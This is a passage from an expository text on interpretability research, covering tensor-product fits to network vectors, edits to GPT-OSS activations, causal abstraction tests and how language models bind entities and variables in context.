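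### How the fitting works

A recurrent network reads a list one letter at a time and updates a single vector after each letter. Suppose its encoder turns "Q M Z C" into 64 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into "C Z M Q". In their 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues trained ten such networks to reverse lists, and all ten reversed every new list in the test set. The decoder receives only the 64 numbers, so they must encode which letters were in the list and where.

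The fillers here are the letters, but the roles require a guess. The study tried five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
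| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The bag of words gives every letter the same role, so it shows how well an equation can do without any information about order.

The researcher then gives each letter and each role a random vector of 20 numbers and computes a vector for every list:

v = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b.

Each product has 20 × 20 = 400 entries. The matrix W reduces these to 64, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the average squared difference between v and the network's own vector for the same list. The network's weights stay fixed, and the fitting never uses the network's answers.

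Finally, the researcher gives v to the network's decoder, using lists that were not used in the fitting. The approximation accuracy is the proportion of these lists for which the whole output is correct. With bidirectional roles, this accuracy was at least 99.98 per cent for each of the ten networks, so one equation could replace the entire encoder.

The method depends heavily on W. A network might use a tensor product code with rotated or stretched axes, which comparing individual numbers would not reveal. In an early test on a network that reversed digits, the best accuracy was 99 per cent with W and 0.1 per cent without it.

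Once the researcher has chosen the roles, the equation is quite restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for example, it implies that

v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z),

because everything cancels except V in first place, M in second and Z in third. Nothing in the design of a recurrent network makes its vectors obey this rule.

### Digits and commands

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method with recurrent networks that processed lists of one to six digits. The best roles depended on the task:

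| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Sorting doesn't require the original order, and the networks that learned to sort had apparently discarded most of it. On the reversal task, where the lists had up to six right-to-left positions, accuracy improved as the role vectors grew to six numbers and then levelled off. This matches Smolensky's theorem, which implies that exact unbinding of six roles requires role vectors of at least six numbers.

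The method also failed in some cases. Some networks read and wrote the list in both directions at once, and no role scheme approximated their copying with an accuracy above 0.18. These networks copied only 83 per cent of lists correctly, so they may never have learned a reliable code for order. The results for four English sentence encoders were more disappointing, because a bag of words described their vectors nearly as well as any structured scheme. The 2018 study suggests that the encoders' training tasks may not have depended much on sentence structure.

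A poor fit can also mean that the researcher guessed the wrong roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a second network to choose the roles from a set of 50. They studied a recurrent network that translated commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions such as "turn left, turn left, jump". The learned roles reached 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 44 per cent for the best hand-made scheme.

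People could interpret the learned roles. One occurred only in commands containing "after", and others marked the last word of each half of such a command, where "twice" or "thrice" appears if the half contains either. Soulos and colleagues used the training commands to write symbolic rules for assigning the roles. These rules predicted every role correctly in 98.7 per cent of the test commands.

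They also introduced a way to edit constituents, which they called constituent surgery. The command "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" requires three rounds of jumping, followed by "turn left, run, turn left, run". They subtracted the equation's vector for "run" in its role and added the one for "look" in the same role. The network then ended its output with "turn left, look, turn left, look" and left the jumping unchanged. They went on to edit other words in the same command, making up to five edits in a row, and the output kept changing as the equation predicted. Even with learned roles, the same four sentence encoders still showed no evidence of compositional structure.

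### Four kinds of small network

The early studies covered only recurrent networks, so the code might have been peculiar to that design. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues compared recurrent networks with a multi-layer perceptron, which takes in the whole list at once, and an ordinary transformer. The transformer's encoder produces a vector for each letter, which may need to represent only that letter. They therefore also built a bottleneck transformer, whose decoder can use only the vector at the first position, so that vector must encode the whole list.

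They trained ten networks of each architecture to copy, reverse and interleave lists of up to six letters. With bidirectional roles, the equation's average accuracy was above 0.99 for 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and 0.973 for the bottleneck transformer on reversal. Edits that replaced a letter were almost perfectly accurate in the three architectures that represent each list as a single vector.

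The bidirectional scheme, with 21 roles, fit better in every case than the neighbour scheme, with 729, so its advantage did not come from having more numbers to adjust. A transformer and a recurrent network process a list in very different ways, so their agreement suggests that the code comes more from the task than from the architecture.

### Whole sentences at the full stop

A language model has one vector per token at each layer, so it isn't obvious which vector represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop's vector, the first that can draw on every word of the sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven open models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b.

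To find out what these vectors contain, they trained a separate small transformer to write out the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. This decoder was always right on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and its accuracy was usually above 85 per cent on lists of three to five nouns. On more complex sentences, with relative clauses, passives and conjunctions, its accuracy was usually above 50 per cent, counting only word-for-word matches.

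The researchers then fitted the equation to the vectors and gave the fitted vectors to the same decoder. With subject, verb and object as roles, the decoder still reproduced every simple sentence. For lists, vectors fitted with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real ones. Defining each noun's role by the preceding noun worked much worse, although that scheme had 301 roles instead of 12.

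For complex sentences, they compared bidirectional roles with syntactic ones, which specify how a word is connected to the main verb. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" would have the role "adjective of the subject of the main verb". The bidirectional roles, which are based on word order, did clearly better. This might have been because the decoder had to reproduce the words in order, so they trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. Bidirectional roles still did best. A full stop's vector in these models seems to store the sentence mainly as a sequence of words, and a decoder trained to produce the grammar can work it out from that sequence.

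This experiment has the same weakness as a linear probe. The new decoder relies on the structure in the vectors, but the language model may not.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test the model itself, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks and replaced its own vectors while it was working. The examples below are simplified:

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
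| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. |
| Code execution | Put Q in front of the list y, where y is S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The detective recognized the editor. | The detective recognizes the editor. |
| Question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

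GPT-OSS got 76 per cent of the syllogisms and 94 per cent of the passives right, and scored above 96 per cent on the rest.

The most successful equation assumed that each token's vector contains that token and every token before it. Each contained token's role combines its own position with the position of the token whose vector contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" has three bindings: "the" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun, and "helped" as the verb. Each of these roles also includes the verb's position, because the vector belongs to the verb. This allows an adjective, for instance, to affect the noun it describes differently from other nouns in the sentence.

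The researchers fitted a separate equation for each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers. They replaced the vectors of every token in the variable part of the prompt, at every layer, with the equations' outputs and let the model generate its answer. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The equations encode only which symbols occur and where, so GPT-OSS still had to compute the answer from the replacement vectors.

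Equations that put a single token in each vector did worse, which is evidence that the vectors combine several pieces of information. Roles based on the structure of the task did better than roles based on word order in all six tasks, but only slightly in the three language tasks. The structure-based roles had the advantage of being more numerous in five tasks, but in syllogisms they did better despite being fewer (1,772 against 1,956).

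### Changing a spy into an astronaut

The equation also predicts how to change part of a representation. Suppose GPT-OSS is turning "The spy helped the poet" into the passive, and a researcher wants it to behave as if the spy were an astronaut. Every vector from "spy" onwards should contain a binding for "spy", so the researcher changes each of them:

h_new = h − W(spy ⊗ r) + W(astronaut ⊗ r).

The role r is different for every token. In the vector for "helped", it is the subject noun relative to the verb, and in the vector for "poet", it is the subject noun relative to the object noun. The vector for the first "The" stays the same, because a word cannot affect the vectors before it. That leaves five vectors to change at each of 25 layers (for "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop), or 125 in all. The vectors for the formatting tokens after the sentence need the same kind of change.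 If GPT-OSS uses the code that the equation describes, it should then answer "The poet was helped by the astronaut".

The researcher computes this change from the equation, without running the model on a sentence about an astronaut helping a poet. Activation patching, by contrast, copies activations from a run on another input.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and GPT-OSS gave the intended answer in 90.3 per cent of cases on average. This table gives a selection of the results:

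| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic expression | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 0.978 |
| Change one element of a list in a piece of code | 0.99 |
| Change which function the code calls | 0.95 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |

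In one arithmetic example, replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

They also tried editing only the vector of the word they wanted to change. This worked almost as well for replacing a filler, such as one noun with another, but much less well for changing a role, such as moving an adjective. GPT-OSS apparently gets a word's identity mainly from that word's own vector, but spreads the information about how the words fit together, including that word's role, over many tokens.

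Moving an adjective might only mean changing its numbered place in the sentence. To check, the researchers used pairs of edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in grammar. Moving "popular" from before "tutor" to before "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both of these sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

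In the first sentence, the adjective moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the direct object. In the second, it moves from the direct object to a phrase attached to that object. Each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other's, whereas edits that only changed word order would have worked on both. The separation was less clean with relative clauses. In the worst case, the matching edits succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, but the mismatched ones also succeeded 39 and 61 per cent of the time. Word order therefore explains part of the effect for some constructions, though grammar matters in all of them.

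### Why a good fit does not show binding

So far, none of these results rules out the million-vector method, in which cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have unrelated vectors. The reason is that W can undo the binding. Suppose John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). Each product then has a single 1, in a different place for each pair:

| Pair | Product f ⊗ r | W times the product |
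|---|---|---|
| John, agent | (1, 0; 0, 0) | first column of W |
| John, patient | (0, 1; 0, 0) | second column of W |
| Mary, agent | (0, 0; 1, 0) | third column of W |
| Mary, patient | (0, 0; 0, 1) | fourth column of W |

The columns of W can be any vectors, so each pair can have a vector unrelated to the other three. This is also true of codes that aren't local, as long as the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too. All their products are then linearly independent, so for any choice of target vectors, some matrix W maps each product to its target.

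This could have happened in the experiments. The equations for the lists used vectors of 300 numbers for 300 nouns and vectors of 100 numbers for 12 roles, which is enough to give each of the 3,600 pairs an arbitrary vector. The equations for GPT-OSS had less freedom, because their role vectors had only 50 numbers to distinguish anywhere from 185 to 3,771 roles.

A good fit still shows that the pairs' contributions add up and that each depends only on its own filler and role. The rule about Q M Z and V M Z follows from this alone, so it also holds for a network with unrelated vectors. The edits would also succeed in such a network, because subtracting spy-as-subject and adding astronaut-as-subject works just as well if each is an indivisible item.

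### Withholding pairs from the fit

Binding does matter for pairs missing from the fitting data. Suppose the data contain C in every position except third, and other letters in third position. If the network builds its vectors from separate codes for letters and positions, the fit can learn the code for C from the other positions and the code for third position from the other letters. Multiplying the two codes then gives the right vector for C in third position. If the network has an unrelated vector for each pair, the data provide no information about the vector for the missing pair.

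When fitting the equation, McCoy and colleagues kept A out of first place, B out of second, and so on through F out of sixth. Counting from the end, they also kept A out of sixth-from-last place, B out of fifth-from-last, and so on through F out of last. The network had seen all these pairs in training, so the test examines how its vectors are organised, not whether it can handle new combinations. A network can fail on new combinations even when its codes are compositional.

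They compared the results with a generous baseline. In the list "A M C D Q W", for example, A, C and D are in withheld positions. An equation without binding can place M, Q and W. The baseline assumes that it also preserves the identities of the other three letters, but not their order. Those letters can then only be placed at random, and only one of the 3! = 6 arrangements is right. With n withheld pairs, the chance of a correct answer is 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pairs, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five.

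To check the test, they built one encoder that used a tensor product and another that gave every pair its own random vector. The equation fitted both well on familiar pairs, but on withheld pairs it succeeded with the tensor-product encoder and failed completely with the other. High approximation accuracy on familiar pairs is therefore possible without any binding.

Without a further constraint, training may find a solution with arbitrary vectors even if a solution with binding would fit equally well. For this test, the researchers therefore also penalized every dimension that the filler or role vectors use, because fewer dimensions leave less room for arbitrary vectors. The penalty is the sum of the dimensions' lengths, where a dimension's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values across all vectors. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (4, 0) use one dimension and have a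 penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5, whereas (3, 0) and (0, 4) use two and have a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7.

For the full-stop vectors, the penalty raised accuracy with five withheld pairs from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90 in Gemma, Llama and OLMo. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using withheld pairs that were separate from those in the final test. The penalty contains no information about the missing vectors, so the equation could predict them only because the models' codes are regular.

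With larger numbers of withheld pairs, the equation did better than the baseline for:

- 11 of the 12 combinations of small architecture and task, although the scores varied a good deal between runs in some of them;
- the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, except in the first layer of some;
- five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS.

This is the best evidence in the study that trained networks bind fillers to roles, and the million-vector method cannot account for it.

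The exceptions are the ordinary transformer on interleaving and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The equation's failure on the transformer is puzzling because it was completely accurate for the pairs used to set the penalty, B in second place and E in fifth. Its accuracy may depend on the particular letters or positions.

While the researchers were setting the penalty, the equation scored 0.43 on arithmetic with two pairs withheld, below the baseline of 0.5. One possible reason is that there are only ten digits, and withholding three from each place leaves little to learn from. Another is that GPT-OSS has partly separate codes for the same digit in different places. Yet replacing or swapping numbers in the same task succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. An edit can work almost perfectly where there is no good evidence of binding, so the other edits' high success rates don't establish binding either.

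### Is the structure only approximate?

McCoy and colleagues argue that their results support limitivism, the view that networks realise symbol systems only approximately. They reject eliminativism because edits to the symbolic parts change the model's behaviour in the intended way. They reject implementationalism because the match is imperfect. For example, the edits to GPT-OSS succeed 90.3 per cent of the time.

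The success of the edits is strong evidence against eliminativism, at least for these tasks. Their success rate of only 90.3 per cent is weaker evidence against implementationalism, because the equation might have the wrong roles or an imperfect fit, and then some edits would fail even in a perfect symbol system. GPT-OSS also gets a quarter of the syllogisms wrong without any edits.

McCoy and colleagues' more interesting evidence comes from the decoder that reconstructs complex sentences from the full stop's vector. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reproduced 71 per cent of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96 per cent from those produced by the fitted equation, even though it had trained only on the model's vectors. Their explanation is that the model's vectors have a symbolic structure with imperfections, and that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, which the equation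 reproduced without the imperfections.

The improvement shows that the decoder relies on something the equation captures. But it would also occur if the vectors contained an exact symbolic code plus unrelated noise, since fitting one equation to many sentences averages out noise. An implementationalist could accept that explanation. The part the equation misses might not be noise, because a full stop's vector may also carry information about what is likely to come next, which would interfere with a decoder meant to recover only the previous sentence.

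The equation can also restore information that the model has lost, because it computes its vector from the actual words of the sentence. Suppose the model records an adjective at a strength of 1 in three quarters of sentences and drops it from the rest. An equation that must use the same strength every time fits best at 0.75. A decoder that reports the adjective whenever its strength exceeds 0.5 will then be right for 75 per cent of the real vectors and all of the fitted ones. This rise in accuracy comes from restoring the missing adjectives, so it would be weak evidence of the quality of the model's code.

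Replacing the vectors in GPT-OSS is a better test, because it removes the leftover from the model's own vectors. Accuracy dropped by at most 2.36 points, which favours implementationalism over limitivism. However, the tasks made this result likely. A short symbolic program could do all six perfectly, as McCoy and colleagues point out, so anything non-symbolic has little to contribute. They expect the leftover to matter in ordinary language, where rules have to be combined with statistical judgements.

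The scoring counts only correct answers, so it does not show whether GPT-OSS gets the same syllogisms wrong with the fitted vectors as with its own. If the errors were the same, the symbolic description would explain them too. If they fell on different problems, the part of the original vectors that the fit misses would be affecting the answers, even though the number of correct answers stayed the same.

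McCoy and colleagues don't specify which limit the networks are approaching. The candidates include more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision and less noise. Until someone specifies the limit, limitivism doesn't predict when these models should make errors.

### What the equation leaves out

For each GPT-OSS task, the researchers still had to write rules for assigning roles, based on their own knowledge of arithmetic, logic, code or grammar. Soulos and colleagues showed that a network can learn the roles instead, but only for a small artificial language and a single vector per command. A good fit shows that the scheme includes what the network encodes, but the scheme may also include information that the network does not encode. For example, bidirectional roles can imitate left-to-right ones by ignoring the distance from the end.

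The texts were also narrow. The arithmetic problems had three numbers between −9 and 9, and the sentences came from small grammars with a limited vocabulary. The withheld-pair test mostly used just one sentence pattern per task, so that a withheld word couldn't appear in a similar position. Even so, the analysis of GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time. Ordinary prose would be harder to analyse, because the list of possible roles would be much longer and much less certain.

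Most of the mechanism also remains unexplained. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the networks compute tensor products. They compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow. The edits show that later stages of the model depend on the bindings, but not which attention heads or MLPs use them or what operations those components perform.

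The equation also does not identify which binding method a network uses. All the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear transformation, so DISCOVER can succeed with any of them. The 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues compared several binding methods on a network that reversed digits. With right-to-left roles, the tensor product reached an accuracy of 0.99. Multiplying matching entries of the two vectors was equally accurate with about a fifth as many parameters, and Plate's circular convolution reached 0.96.

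A network could also bind by reference. It might attach the same arbitrary tag to a person and to that person's city, and later use the tag to look up the city. In *Relational Composition* (2024), Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such tags, known as ID vectors, may have no meaning in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. A researcher who looks only for directions that stand for recognisable concepts could therefore find the person and the city but miss the tag that connects them.

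## Experiments that change variables and bindings inside models

The edits to GPT-OSS changed words and roles in the prompt. A symbolic program also computes quantities that the prompt doesn't contain, such as the sum of the first two numbers in 1 + 2 + 3. If a network runs such a program, it should represent that intermediate sum, and changing the sum should change the final answer as it would in the program. Researchers test this by copying some of the network's internal activations from one run into another. Several networks have passed, but almost any network can pass for almost any program if the test is flexible enough.

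### When a network implements an algorithm

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the result. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three digits. An algorithm for this task might first compute x = a + b and then x + c. Suppose researchers think the network does the same and holds x in a particular group of units. They run it on 4 + 5 + 6 and save the state of that group. Then they run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the group's state with the saved one before the network finishes. In the algorithm, replacing x = 3 with x = 9 changes the answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12, so if they are right, the network should also output 12.

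One successful swap is weak evidence that the group holds a + b. If the group held b + c, the network would compute 1 + 11, which is also 12, and if it held a + c, the network would compute 10 + 2, which is 12 too. A state saved from 4 + 6 + 9 separates the three hypotheses, because the answer would be 13 if the group held a + b, 16 if it held b + c, and 15 if it held a + c. If the network doesn't use the group at all, the answer stays at 6.

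Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. A researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network and specifies a translation τ from the states of these parts to the values of the variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention i,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after τ(i).

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Trained networks rarely meet this condition fully, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions that produce the predicted output. Perfect accuracy would come close to Guarini's strict standard for implementation, at least for the task tested. It would also show that the network uses x, which a probe can't show.

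Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of quantifiers and negations. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88 per cent right on a hard test set, and its internal states partly matched a tree-structured logical algorithm. A recurrent network got 46 per cent right and showed no such match.

### Searching for a variable in a distributed code

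In a distributed code, a variable may not have any units to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

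Suppose a researcher takes h₁ to be the network's copy of p. When p = 0 and q = 1, the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94). The researcher replaces h₁ with 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1. With both inputs now true, the algorithm outputs "true", but the network's total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". The network instead encodes p as the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂. Changing only this combination from 0 to 1 gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

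Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable. The method rotates the layer's vector, swaps the chosen dimensions between two runs, rotates the vector back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The search therefore fits the rotation to the same kind of answer that later determines its score, whereas the fitting of tensor products never used a network's answers.

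Geiger and colleagues tried it on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so it is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. The network answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. The table shows the interchange accuracy for three proposals about the network's intermediate computations, using a version with 16 units per layer and swapping 8 dimensions. Guessing would score about 0.50.

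| Proposed variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These results are the best of three runs, measured on the search's training data. A search limited to whole units reached only 0.60 for the first proposal, so a researcher examining units group by group would have missed the match. By the later layers, either the network has finished using the two comparisons or it holds them in a form that no rotation can isolate.

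The researchers then tested whether the dimensions for "the first pair matches" merely recorded the two objects. They ran a second search inside those dimensions for the identity of the first object, and it scored 0.51, so the network had apparently computed sameness as a separate variable.

The same check gave the opposite result for a BERT model. The model had to judge, for example, that "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". A short program can do this by checking whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, and reversing the answer if the sentences contain "not". The search found variables for the word entailment and the negation in layer 9, both with perfect accuracy. But the part that seemed to hold "taxi entails car" could be split into one part for each word, with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98. The model held a pair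 of words, and its later layers could work out the relation from them. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish which variable a network has. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue more generally that several algorithms can fit the same network.

### How language models retrieve what goes with what

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that the open model families Pythia and LLaMA bind entities to their attributes by reference, using shared tags. In the invented prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome.", on their account, the vectors for Alice and Paris each contain one of a matching pair of tags, and those for Bob and Rome contain another pair. The model finds Alice's city by matching the tags, so swapping Alice's tag with Bob's should swap their cities.

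The tags are less clear-cut than variable names in a program. Points on the line through two working tags often work as tags too, but random vectors don't. The model easily confuses tags that are close together but reliably distinguishes distant ones. Smolensky's limitivism would lead us to expect such errors, because they depend on a measurable distance.

Tags also suit a model that reads from left to right. The vector for "Alice" can't contain "Paris", because the model computes that vector before it reaches the word "Paris". *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the earlier vector can still serve as an address, which the model later associates with the city. Alice's vector may therefore play a part in the binding even if a probe fails to find Paris in it.

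Later studies concluded that the address was a position in the list. If the question is about the second fact in the prompt, the model uses that fact's position to find the answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) call the broader pattern a "lookback". The model gathers information about several items in one token's vector and later uses one item to retrieve another through attention.

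Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that retrieval by position is only part of the story. They paired prompts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They ran the model on the second prompt, saved the vector at the last token just before the model fetched its answer, and inserted it into the run on the first prompt. The new answer depends on what that vector contains:

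| What the vector contains | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| A position: "the second person" | jam |
| A word to look up: "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: "pie" | pie |

With 20 facts in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position when the inserted position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring facts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports the same decline in the role of position towards the middle of the list.

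The model fills the gap by looking up the word or following the pointer, depending on word order. If the answer comes last in its group, as "tea" does in "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can contain information about Tim, so the model can look up "Tim". If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model relies mainly on the pointer, because the vector for "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later.

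A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie". To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the first. Inserting the vector at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to refer to. One layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, the same procedure did produce "cod".

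They combined the three methods in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = L] + w_ref × [i = R].

P is the group that the position picks out, L is the group that contains the word, and R is the group that contains the pointer's target. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the word and the pointer each support exactly one group. N is a bell curve whose width σ depends on P, so position also gives some support to neighbouring groups. The weights for the word and the pointer vary with L and R. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities. A theory with position alone, and no spread to neighbours, scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely (0.50).

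The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. The exact symbolic rule "fetch the item from group P" works for two or three facts but fails in the middle of a long list, and the formula describes how it fails. This is a good example of what a limitivist has to supply. But the researchers fitted the width of the curve to the model's behaviour, and nobody has derived that width from the architecture or the training.

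*Mixing Mechanisms* copies a whole vector, so it doesn't show where in the vector each kind of information is. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for separate subspaces for position and for the word in the vectors that attention compares, and intervenes on those subspaces. Facts that change are harder to study. If a prompt puts objects in boxes and then moves them, a conventional program would update its record after each move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds that language models tend to gather the relevant statements when they reach the question, instead of keeping a running record of every box. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identifies circuits that handle one swap between boxes and preserve much of the model's performance, but does not test them on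 longer series of changes.

### Variables that stand for any word

Position, word and pointer each lead to a particular item in the prompt, but a symbol system also needs variables that can stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such variables in Llama3-70B with a pattern-completion task. Each prompt gave two examples of a rule and the start of a third, such as "cat blue cat, tree six tree, moon fork …". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "moon", whereas under an ABB rule it would be "fork". The actual prompts used random tokens so that the model couldn't rely on familiar word associations, and it got 95 per cent of them right.

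Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads, the separate units within a transformer's attention modules:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the other two and represent it as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the As and Bs of the examples to predict which comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

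To show that the early heads represent roles rather than words, the researchers compared examples such as "cat blue cat" and "blue cat cat". Both end in "cat", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying activations at the final "cat" from one prompt to the other changes neither the word nor its position, so if the answer changes from "moon" to "fork", those activations must have represented the role. The effect appeared at the last word of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Another comparison kept the rule but swapped the two words of the unfinished example. There, copying activations had an effect in later layers, where the retrieval heads are.

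In tensor product terms, the third stage recovers a filler from its role. The roles are more abstract than "first" or "subject", because the model must infer them from which words match. However, the evidence comes from one model and two short rules.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on a similar task to find out when such roles develop. They averaged the activations at the last word of many ABA examples to get a vector for role A, and did the same with ABB examples for role B. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first vector and added the second at every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gave the other rule's answer.

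| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |
| Any word can be A or B | 98% |
| Each word is always A or always B | near 0% |

The models trained on only 200 examples had failed to learn the task, so their result is unsurprising. The last four rows are more informative because those models all handled new examples of the kind they were trained on. So a model can complete patterns correctly without using general roles, and only the intervention reveals whether it uses them. When Li and Webb continued training the models with few words and two rules, the flip rate eventually rose sharply.

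Architecture mattered much less. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the flip rate remained at 100 per cent when the researchers stopped the transformer from sharing weights between positions, or made it use the same weights for queries, keys and values. It fell to about 90 per cent when a small network replaced the usual comparison of queries with keys. Even plain multi-layer perceptrons developed the roles. The small transformers had early heads like those in Llama3-70B, but they applied the rule differently, by rotating the vector at the end of the prompt.

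Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a connectionist architecture allows unsystematic networks as readily as systematic ones. Li and Webb's results support them on this point, since the same transformer developed general roles from some training data and not from others. The results also begin to answer Chalmers's question about which conditions make networks systematic. For this task, varied training data does so across several architectures.

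Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) use a more demanding task in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* Their programs have 17 lines, and every line except the last sets a variable equal to a constant or another variable. After "a = 3" and "b = a", for example, finding the value of b takes two steps. They present the task as a way to study whether a transformer can learn to bind variables in its ordinary activations, without any components designed for symbols.

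### Can any network pass for any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search rotates a vector, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated translations. There are reasons to want them, since networks may encode some information in curved or otherwise nonlinear forms. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the translation, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

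- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The first condition holds for text. The researchers proved that, without rounding, the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

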